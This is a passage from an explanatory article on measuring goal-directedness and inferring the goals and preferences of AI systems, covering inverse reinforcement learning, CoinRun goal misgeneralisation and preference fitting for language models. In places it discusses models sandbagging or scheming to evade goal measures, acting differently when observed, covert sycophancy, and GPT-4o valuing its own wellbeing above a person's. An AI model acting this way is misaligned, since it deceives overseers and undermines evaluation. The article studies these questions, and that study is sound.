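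The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues found a similar order, with exceptions among the Gemini models, when they counted how often a model measured a block before answering, and when they looked at how far it persisted in rebuilding a tower that kept falling. This is some evidence that the score reflects a property of the model and not just of one task, though all the tasks involved stacking blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on the two-block tower, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measuring skill should have allowed. All eight models are now several generations old, so the experiment is more useful as a trial of the method than as a guide to current systems.

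The method assumes that models try harder on the small tasks than on the large ones. A model that made equally little effort on both would appear to have little ability and to be using all of it. Everitt and colleagues think their results support the assumption, because the models did worse on the large tasks and longer conversations did not fully explain the drop. But a model that deliberately underperformed on the small tasks could still get a high score. The method also measures only how far a model pursues the goal it was given, so the score would not reveal whether the model was scheming in pursuit of another goal.

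Applying the two formulas to four imaginary mice, each told to get the cheese, shows how far apart they can be.

| Mouse | MEG (nats) | Share of capability used |
|---|---|---|
| Good nose, always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | 1 |
| Good nose, goes towards it 80 percent of the time | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Nose that is right 80 percent of the time, always follows it | 0.19 | 1 |
| Good nose, always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | -1 |

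The last mouse ties for the highest score on one measure and has the lowest on the other. MacDermott and colleagues could raise the third mouse's score to 0.69 by adding what it smells to the causal model, because its moves would then be perfectly predictable from the smell. But they would have to know what the mouse can smell, which is the kind of thing Everitt and colleagues test separately.

### Agents, devices and random rewards

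MEG compares a goal with chance, but there are other ways to predict behaviour without a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the hypothesis that a system is an agent pursuing a goal with the hypothesis that it is a device reacting to its inputs by a fixed rule. They treat the two as equally likely at the start and use Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_{\text{agent}}}{M_{\text{agent}} + M_{\text{device}}}$$

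Here each $M$ is the probability of the observed behaviour under one of the hypotheses, averaged over many possible agents or devices.

Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid containing four coloured balloons, each of which could be its goal. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its behaviour was more than 900 times as probable for an agent as for a device. Their method still classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. The method classified a triangle that went round in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, as a device. It classified a triangle that headed for one balloon and then changed course for another as an agent only if the observer allowed for goals to change. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer and call the result a subjective probability.

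Orseau and colleagues' definition and MEG would give different results for a thermostat. If it always turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, the goal of keeping the room at the right temperature predicts every switch, so it gets the maximum MEG score. But a simple rule also predicts every switch, and Orseau and colleagues say that describing a thermostat by its goal is about as simple as describing it by a rule. Their definition would therefore put the probability that it is an agent near one half.

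*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) scores a policy by how many times more likely it is to result from picking a reward function at random and finding a policy that does well on it than from picking a policy at random. Xu and Rivera estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell the two sorts of policy apart. If the classifier gives a 90 percent probability that a policy came from a reward function, the policy scores 0.9/0.1, or 9. In another version, most situations carry no reward, so the system has to look further ahead.

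Xu and Rivera argue informally that a policy that looks only one step ahead will score low on their measure, because many other policies would do just as well on the same reward. An animal that always grabbed any food within reach, and never planned further, could therefore get a top score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure and a poor one on Xu and Rivera's.

Xu and Rivera also trained versions of Llama-2-7B, a small language model released by Meta, on maths problems. Some versions received feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), and others on only one or ten tokens per answer. A classifier could largely identify which models had received sparser feedback from their internal activity, even when they had been trained on a different set of problems. This shows that a model's training leaves detectable traces, but not that sparser feedback made the model more goal-directed.

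None of these definitions has become standard. In 2026, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reported that there was still no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents.

### Whether any such score is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that a goal-directedness score describes only how well a formal model fits a system and cannot reveal an underlying property of that system.

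Rajcic and Søgaard ask us to imagine the mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for it. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that the mouse scores zero, because it cannot affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard anticipate this reply and note that zero is also the highest score available in that grid, so every mouse gets it, however much it wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues would probably agree, since they say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not show that it is absent. An evaluator could add cheese to the grid and test the mouse again. For an AI system, though, the equivalent test might require offering it a real opportunity to take control of something important, which nobody wants to do.

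Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it might want it now or be content to get it tomorrow. Each of these is a different goal, and they doubt that anyone can define goals precisely enough to separate them outside toy examples. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to objections of this kind that a measure like MEG makes the interpretation explicit, because the score is always relative to a stated objective. Two laboratories that agreed on the variables, the utility function and the environment would get the same number from the same behaviour. That makes the score repeatable, but the laboratories still have to decide which objective to state.

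Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If the two compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, its rival has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a bad sense of smell. The causal model now has loops, and the known ways of solving such problems become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. MacDermott and colleagues could treat the second mouse as part of the environment, since their algorithms only need to run different policies there and observe the results. This works if the second mouse responds to the first in a fixed way, but is less convincing if it learns. An AI agent working in a company would be dealing with people, who learn all the time.

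Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating the measures as practical tools if people state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

A quantity can be relative without being subjective. The speed of a train depends on the frame of reference, but physicists have rules for converting the speed measured from a platform into the speed measured from another train. No general rule converts a mouse's score for cheese into its score for food, or a model's score in one environment into its score in another. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so end up in different places. And if cheese is the only food in the grid, the mouse's behaviour gets the same score for both goals, although the goals predict different behaviour once somebody adds bread.

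## Why behaviour alone does not single out one goal

Working out whether the mouse wants cheese or just food is a simple example of the problem studied in inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each thing that can happen, and a training procedure looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, someone observes the policy and tries to infer the reward function.

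Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal, and the set is large. It always includes the function that gives zero reward to everything, under which every policy is optimal because all policies score the same (The Gradient, *Learning from Humans*). Ng and Russell suggested picking the function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This heuristic rules out the zero function, but the system's real reward function need not be the one with the widest margin.

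### Rewards that differ only on paper

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, proved that the following change to a reward function never alters which policies are best:

$$R'(s, s') = R(s, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $R(s, s')$ is the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a discount, a number below 1 that shrinks rewards for each step of delay. The potential $\Phi$ can assign any number to each state, except that states where the episode ends must get zero. Researchers call this change to the reward "potential shaping".

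Suppose a mouse starts in a hall. A tunnel leads from the hall to a larder, where the mouse eats cheese and the episode ends. Reaching the larder earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns any. Let the discount factor $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let the potential be 20 in the tunnel and 0 in the hall and the larder.

| Move | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
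| Hall to tunnel | 0 | 0 + 18 − 0 = 18 |
| Stay in the tunnel | 0 | 0 + 18 − 20 = −2 |
| Tunnel back to hall | 0 | 0 + 0 − 20 = −20 |
| Tunnel to larder | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 |

The same behaviour is best under both columns of rewards, although the last column alone would suggest that the mouse loved tunnels and hated cheese. Going through the tunnel to the larder is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original rewards and 18 − 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the new ones. Under the new rewards, the mouse gains nothing by running in and out of the tunnel to collect the 18 repeatedly, because going back gives −20 one step later, which discounts to −18. Staying in the tunnel for ever gives −20 in total, which is worse than the −10 for going on to the larder.

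The two reward functions also give the same best route when the house changes. If somebody knocks a hole between the hall and the larder, the direct route is worth 10 under both, and the mouse should take it. We can therefore predict the mouse's behaviour without knowing which function is the real one. But apart from rescaling the rewards, potential shaping is the only change to a reward function that is guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour without further assumptions about the environment.

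### When the system may be irrational

The example of the mouse in the tunnel assumes that the mouse is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a system by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the system's mistakes and biases. The observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and has to infer both $R$ and $p$. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is.

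They also give three explanations that fit every policy, however sensible or strange.

| What the system is rewarded for | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Doing exactly what it does | Always takes the best action |
| Doing anything except what it does | Always takes the worst action |
| Nothing | Follows fixed habits |

Every explanation of behaviour by a goal also has a counterpart with the opposite goal. Suppose one mouse wants cheese and pursues it a little clumsily. A second mouse that hates cheese would make exactly the same moves if it were equally clumsy and its planning were reversed, so that it approached what it was trying to avoid.

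Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity does not justify rejecting the mirror image, which most people would consider needlessly complicated. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. We can calculate the policy from any explanation, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. The three in the table are among the shortest because they need only the policy and a line or two of code. The explanation we would find reasonable has to include more, such as how strong each of the system's biases is. A mirror image needs only a couple more minus signs than the explanation it mirrors.

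That last step is an informal argument about people, who have many biases and whose judgments of rationality vary between cultures and even from day to day. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one that expresses the intended explanation in a single character. An AI system might be simpler than a person. If a chess program contains an explicit scoring rule and a search procedure, the intended explanation may be as short as any other. But its mirror image would be only slightly longer, so simplicity would be a weak reason to reject the mirror image.

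Whether this matters depends on how the inferred goal will be used. Armstrong and Mindermann were thinking of machines that try to give people what they want, and a machine that got the sign of the reward wrong would do the opposite. The problem is smaller for prediction, because the cheese-loving mouse and its mirror image behave identically in every house, so a forecaster can use either description. The two mice would behave differently only if something changed the planner and left the reward alone, for instance if further training corrected the second mouse's backwards planning.

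The mouse with fixed habits is harder to predict. An observer who has seen it in one house knows only part of its policy, and the habits it showed there may be of little use in predicting what it will do in the next house, whereas knowing that a mouse wants cheese would still be of some use.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer a goal from behaviour, we need assumptions about the reward or the planner that we can't get from observation. People often agree about what other people want, so they must already share some of these assumptions. It is less clear that the same assumptions suit a language model.

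### What more data can settle

If the observer does know how the system chooses, behaviour reveals a good deal about its goal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what each kind of data could not settle about the goal, even in unlimited amounts.

| Data | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
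| Choices with random error of a known form | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of one action |
| Error-prone comparisons of any two stretches of events | Only the rewards for impossible moves |

Errors can reveal how strongly a mouse prefers one option to another. A mouse that never errs takes an option worth 10 over one worth 9 as reliably as it takes 10 over 1, so its choices don't show how much more it likes the better option. If a mouse errs more often when the options are closer in value, an observer can infer the strength of its preference from its error rate, provided the observer knows exactly how that rate depends on the difference in value.

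Moving reward between the possible results of an action can make a prediction wrong, even if the action's average value stays the same. Suppose a lever gives the mouse cheese half the time and bread the other half. The mouse may value cheese at 10 and bread at 0, or cheese at 0 and bread at 10, or cheese at −90 and bread at 100. In each case pressing the lever is worth 5 on average, so the mouse presses it equally often. If the lever is then changed to always give cheese, pressing it is worth 10, 0 or −90, and we can't tell which from the old data. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when rewards depend on the result of an action and the odds of those results change, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can assign any value to the action.

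Giving the mouse cheese and bread separately would resolve the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that, in general, combining data sources reduces ambiguity if each rules out something the other allows. Most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so it helps to observe the system in several. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Amin and Singh that observing an optimal system in every possible environment would determine its rewards, except for their scale and zero point. But nobody can observe a system in every possible environment, and real systems are not optimal. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it will never be realistic to eliminate both the ambiguity and the wrong assumptions about how a system chooses, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

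### The coin at the end of the level

When two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, a system can learn the wrong one. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level. It still played well but no longer seemed to be playing for the coin, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

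The 100,000 levels varied in many ways, but the coin was always at the end, so they could not separate "get the coin" from "go to the end". When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze with a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept relying on location until they spread the cheese over quite a large area. There doesn't seem to be a general rule for how much variety is enough.

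When the intended goal and a substitute goal require the same behaviour, a good score doesn't show which one an agent is pursuing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes game levels where this is the case from levels where the two goals require different behaviour. In two games about a mouse and cheese, every training method tested produced agents that did well on levels where the goals require the same behaviour, including agents that pursued the substitute goal on levels where they differ.

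"Go to the end" is itself ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which suggests that it was moving right. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone who looked at the critic would have inferred a different goal than someone who watched the agent. A further experiment might also distinguish moving right from moving away from the start.

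*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the general problem. Suppose the same behaviour is best for two goals in every training situation, and the training procedure could produce any agent that behaves well in those situations. Then it could produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in other situations. In the paper's example, an engineer trains a model to say whether code is correct, and marks all its answers correctly. The model may learn to say whether the code is correct, or whether the engineer would think it is. The two answers differ only when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is when the engineer most needs the model's help.

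The proof shows only that this can happen. Real training procedures are more likely to produce some goals than others, and Langosco and colleagues expect them to produce goals that are easier to learn. Someone who understood these biases well could predict which of two goals a model would acquire, even if both fitted its behaviour in training.

### Inferring the objectives of language models

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models. The researchers trained two small models to avoid toxic language, using an automatic toxicity detector as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward by comparing what the models wrote before and after the training. For the smaller model they obtained 60 candidate reward functions, one from each pass of the fitting procedure. Eight of these separated toxic from harmless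 text about equally well, but some of the eight mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers regard this as a strength because developers can choose the function that suits them, but it is a weakness in a measurement because the choice reflects what the developer wants rather than what the model does.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the candidate rewards and gives each a probability. The researchers worked with models of up to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. As they added data in five rounds, the probability concentrated on fewer candidates. Uncertainty about a text's reward rose with the text's distance from the data they had used (correlation 0.989), so it gives some warning of where the method may be unreliable. When they trained the original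 model again with the reward recovered in the first round, it learned to produce evasive, broken text, but rewards from later rounds reduced its toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

Bou and colleagues could make that comparison because they had chosen the true reward themselves. They also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, that each reply was a separate choice, and that the trained model preferred its own replies to the original model's. The last assumption rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image. If the true reward is not among the candidates, more data can increase confidence in a wrong one. An auditor who wanted to know whether a deployed model cared about staying switched on would have to include that goal among the candidates and give the model choices in which having the goal would affect what it chose.

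### Whether physics has the same problem

Physicists also face underdetermination, and they still make good predictions. Any finite set of measurements fits many possible laws, and some choices have no right answer, such as the height from which to measure gravitational energy, which doesn't affect any prediction. Potential shaping is very similar, because adding a potential to the mouse's rewards doesn't change any prediction either.

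An irrational mouse's behaviour depends on both its goal and how it pursues that goal, much as a thermometer's reading depends on both the temperature and the way its liquid expands. Regnault made progress on the thermometer problem by comparing instruments. Comparing observations of behaviour would not rule out a mirror image of the mouse, which has the opposite goal but pursues it so badly that it behaves identically. Someone who only wants to forecast behaviour can accept this ambiguity, because both explanations give the same predictions.

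Two possible goals, such as cheese and food, or the coin and the right-hand end, are like two physical laws that make the same predictions in Nevada but different ones in the Soviet Union. In both cases, the way to tell them apart is to test where their predictions differ. But physicists have more knowledge to help them choose where to test. Plutonium behaves the same way in every bomb, so what they learn from one explosion helps with the next. In CoinRun, changing 2 percent of the training levels was enough to produce an agent that behaved as if it had a different goal, so a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

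Unlike the rocks a seismologist studies, an AI model can behave differently when it believes it is being observed. To distinguish a model whose goal is to follow the rules from one whose goal is only to avoid being caught, an evaluator who relies on behaviour has to check what the model does when it believes nobody will check.

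## Fitting preferences to a model's choices

To infer the strength of a preference from a system's errors, researchers need many repeated choices, which are easy to get from language models. They can ask a model to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes and repeat each question in a fresh conversation, where the model has no record of its earlier answer.

### From choices to numbers

Researchers start with a list of outcomes, such as a 10 percent fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They show the model two of them, labelled A and B, and tell it to reply with one letter. They ask in both orders, usually several times, and count how often the model picks each outcome. They force a choice because developers train models to hedge on open questions about values. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the same models show leanings when they have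 to pick.

The next step is to find numbers that explain the choices. In a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, the utility of each outcome $x$ varies from one occasion to the next around an average $\mu_x$, with standard deviation $\sigma_x$. The chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. Let $d = \mu_x - \mu_y$ be the gap between two averages, and let $w$ be the combined spread, with $w^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$. If the variation follows a bell curve, then

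$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d / w)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A computer searches for the averages and standard deviations that make the observed choices most probable. If two averages are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model should pick the better outcome $\Phi(0.71)$, or 76 percent, of the time.

The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, replaces the bell curve with the formula for noisy choice that the economist applied to the shutdown script. Researchers often convert its scores to the Elo scale, which chess players use for their ratings:

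$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_x - s_y)/400}}$$

When two options are 600 points apart, the model picks the higher-scoring one about 97 percent of the time, since $1/(1 + 10^{-600/400}) \approx 0.97$.

| Elo gap | How often the model picks the higher-scoring option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent |
| 100 | 64 percent |
| 200 | 76 percent |
| 310 | 86 percent |
| 600 | 97 percent |

Fitting produces scores even for a model that answers at random, so researchers check whether the scores mean anything. One check looks for cycles, in which a model picks the kayak over the parrot, the parrot over the horse and the horse over the kayak. If every choice were a coin flip, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle. Another check leaves some pairs out of the fit and tests whether the scores predict the model's choices on them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) held out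 5 percent of pairs and predicted at least 85 percent of those choices correctly in each of the 28 combinations of model and subject. The fitted preferences still did not work as incentives.

### What the scores mean

If the scores pass these checks, a single ranking summarises the model's choices well, and the gaps between scores predict how consistently it will choose in similar pairs. These gaps are measured relative to the model's inconsistency. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) makes this explicit by setting the standard deviation to 1 for every outcome. If a model became twice as erratic and nothing else changed, every gap would halve. If a model always made the same choice in each pair, its choices would show only the ranking, not the size of the gaps.

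Scores from different models therefore have no common unit. If one model picks the parrot over the kayak 97 percent of the time and another does 76 percent of the time, the gaps between the two options' scores are 600 and 200 points. The first model doesn't necessarily prefer the parrot three times as strongly, though. It may just choose more consistently. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) faces the same problem when it compares a single model playing different characters, and rescales each character's scores first. Scores from different models also have no common zero, and there are no fixed reference points for aligning their scales.

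The scores also don't show why a model chooses as it does, because different causes could produce the same percentages. A model might pick the parrot because it is in some sense drawn to parrots, because people in its training text like parrots, or because it is predicting what a friendly assistant would say.

### "Utility Engineering"

The most ambitious study of this kind is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They used 500 outcomes and 23 models, ranging from very small ones to the leading models of 2024, and asked most questions ten times. To avoid asking about all 124,750 possible pairs, they used a program that repeatedly selected pairs whose scores were close or whose outcomes had been compared least.

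More capable models had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The fitted utilities also predicted these models' choices better. Their preferences over gambles were more consistent too. For example, the utility of a 50 percent chance of $100 was closer to the average of the utilities of $100 and of nothing than it was in less capable models. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that these become more coherent as models grow.

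They also worked out exchange rates between lives in different countries. For each country $X$, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving $N$ lives:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

They then looked for the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves gave equal utility. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. The same method implied that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

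A ratio of ten to one may reflect only a weak preference. Suppose the two countries' curves have the same slope $a$. Ten American lives then have the same utility as one Japanese life if, for equal numbers of lives, the utility of the Japanese lives is higher by $a \ln 10$, or about $2.3a$. If $a$ is 1, and the standard deviations are 1 as before, the model would save the Japanese lives over an equal number of American lives 95 percent of the time. If $a$ is 0.2, it would do so only 63 percent of the time. The ratio is then large mostly because the number of lives at stake has little effect on the model's choices.

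Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such results describe a stable property of the model. They gave five leading models 180 survey questions, and changed only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or with words. The answers often moved by more than the standard deviation between human respondents' countries. In another test, the models compared job applicants' cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions. They also repeated the comparison of countries, using GPT-4o. It favoured some countries when it had to take a side, but chose "no preference" for every pair when that option was available.

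Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks, which suggested the opposite. They translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typing errors, changed the option labels and put long passages of software code before the questions. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

Both sets of results could be right. The 500 outcomes include receiving a kayak and an asteroid devastating the Earth, and a typing error is very unlikely to reverse a model's ranking of those two. Two versions of a test can therefore correlate strongly across all the outcomes and still disagree about close comparisons. GPT-4o probably values lives in different countries closely enough that testing which it values more requires a more demanding check than that correlation.

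Researchers have kept using the method while varying its conditions. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses the same question with and without letting the model reason before it answers, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) examines how a model's deployment setting changes its preferences.

### Making models do what they choose

Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured stated preferences, so a model's choice of an option about global poverty, for example, had no effect on global poverty. People often choose differently when they have to live with the result. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models from ten providers carry out the tasks they picked. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to OpenAI's GPT 5.4.

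One experiment had models choose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues. Models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, even when the tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of text. A model that only preferred short answers would have avoided long creative tasks just as much. The difference grew with capability among the nine models that always reasoned before answering (correlation 0.83). Among the nine that didn't, the correlation was 0.58, which could plausibly be due to chance.

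In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, with most of the questions taken from the website Quora. Wang and colleagues had each model label the questions for features such as quality, obscenity and whether an honest answer would be unwelcome. Questions rated high for unwelcome answers scored 310 points lower on average, holding the other labelled features constant. With that gap, a model would avoid the question with the unwelcome answer about 86 percent of the time if the two were otherwise alike. Obscenity lowered the score by 463 points.

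Wang and colleagues call the avoidance of unwelcome truths covert sycophancy, because a model that used to flatter people might now avoid questions where it would have to disappoint them. The scores can't show whether the models have that motive. The models might be avoiding something unlabelled that tends to accompany unwelcome truths, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the same is possible for all their labels.

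The same caution applies to what Wang and colleagues call leisure. They let models write about anything, then used a language model to invent questions that would prompt similar essays. Nearly every model preferred these questions to the real ones, often by hundreds of points. These choices are consistent both with models enjoying such topics and with models tending to choose questions whose answers resemble what they would write anyway. Wang and colleagues use "preference" only to mean a disposition to choose.

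A third experiment used 180 work tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark based on real occupations. The models chose professional and technical tasks more often than real estate tasks, but they agreed with each other less about the tasks than they had about the questions. The models began the tasks they chose, but the software cut them off without warning after 300 tokens to save money.

Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models. On the questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67. But some weaker models kept picking whichever option came first or second, which can also create cycles. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and −0.25 for the work tasks, and the latter is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models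 because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. But the cause matters when judging whether capable models have more settled values, because a model that stops favouring the first option may produce fewer cycles without its preferences becoming more settled.

### When a model favours a position

People's moral judgments also depend on the order in which they see the scenarios, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether such effects are larger in language models. They can be very large. When choosing between Wang and colleagues' work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 points, equivalent to odds of 257 to 1 between two equally attractive tasks. The bias can also change direction with the type of choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option by 284 points when choosing questions, but the first by 196 when choosing work.

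The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the answers. This prevents the bias from favouring any particular outcome, but it can also hide a preference. If a model prefers the parrot to the kayak by 100 points but favours whatever comes first by 600, it can choose the first option both times and appear indifferent.

| Order | Net advantage of the parrot | How often the model picks the parrot |
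|---|---|---|
| Parrot first | 100 + 600 = 700 | 98 percent |
| Kayak first | 100 − 600 = −500 | 5 percent |
| Average of both orders | | 52 percent |

Without the bias, the model would pick the parrot 64 percent of the time, but averaging makes it look almost indifferent. Wang and colleagues instead add a term for position to the Bradley-Terry formula, which would recover the 100 points if the bias were the same for every pair. A single term can't completely remove a bias that varies from pair to pair.

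Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, studied the extreme case, which they call position lock. They compare it to a student who marks the first answer to every question without reading it. An examiner who reverses the options on half the papers will find that the student picks each answer half the time, and may conclude that the student's views are balanced.

Researchers asked nine models about 18 dilemmas that no rule settled. They put each dilemma to each model 40 times, half with the options in one order and half with them reversed. They measured how firmly each model took sides by averaging $2 \times |P - 0.5|$ over the dilemmas, where $P$ is the share of answers in favour of one side. A score of 0 means the model split evenly on every dilemma, and 1 means it always took the same side of each one. They counted a dilemma as locked if the model mostly gave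 the same letter in both orders.

| Model and how it was run | Locked dilemmas | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, subscription command-line tool | 61 percent | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct connection | 39 percent | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning enabled | 22 percent | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, client with little room to reason | 100 percent | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning enabled | 22 percent | 0.63 |

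A truly indifferent model would appear locked on about 34 percent of dilemmas by chance. DeepSeek V4 Flash appeared locked on far more than that in the restricted client, where an auditor would have called it neutral, but it took clear sides once it could reason. Won and colleagues argue that the low score didn't measure values, though they don't treat the answers given with reasoning as the model's true values either. They recommend reporting the share of locked dilemmas next to any such index, and ignoring a low index until the evaluator has ruled out a lock. Locking is less of a problem for findings of clear disagreement between models, because a locked model averages near 50 percent and can't appear firmly opposed to another model.

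Mazeika and colleagues had interpreted the same behaviour differently, arguing that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always answering "A". GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Treating such answers as an even split also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices for a wide range of models.

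This is good evidence that GPT-4o was reading the options. But a bias towards "A" that only a large difference could overcome would produce the same pattern, so the model may still have had a mild preference at $3,000. The car example suggests a useful check. When a model keeps giving the same letter on a dilemma, an evaluator can make one side steadily better. If the answer changes at some point, the two sides were probably close. If it never changes, however lopsided the dilemma becomes, the test isn't measuring the model's preferences.

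### One ranking or several

Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model both assume that a chooser has one ranking and departs from it at random. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes that a language model may have several rankings and use different ones on different occasions.

Several consistent rankings can add up to a cycle, so a model's combined choices can look incoherent even when each choice follows a consistent ranking. Suppose a model ranks parrot, kayak, horse a third of the time; kayak, horse, parrot another third; and horse, parrot, kayak the rest. It will pick the parrot over the kayak two times in three, the kayak over the horse two times in three, and the horse over the parrot two times in three. The same can happen in elections, where it is known as the voting paradox. More generally, as *Asymptotic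 Universal Alignment* (2026) notes, a mixture of Thurstone models need not fit a Thurstone model.

Chawla and colleagues asked seven models that anyone can download to compare 50 items in each of four areas. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, which US city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. If a model has one ranking and equal noise for every item, then whenever it tends to pick $i$ over $j$ and $j$ over $k$, it should pick $i$ over $k$ at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain in nearly every case, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old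 woman over the athlete.

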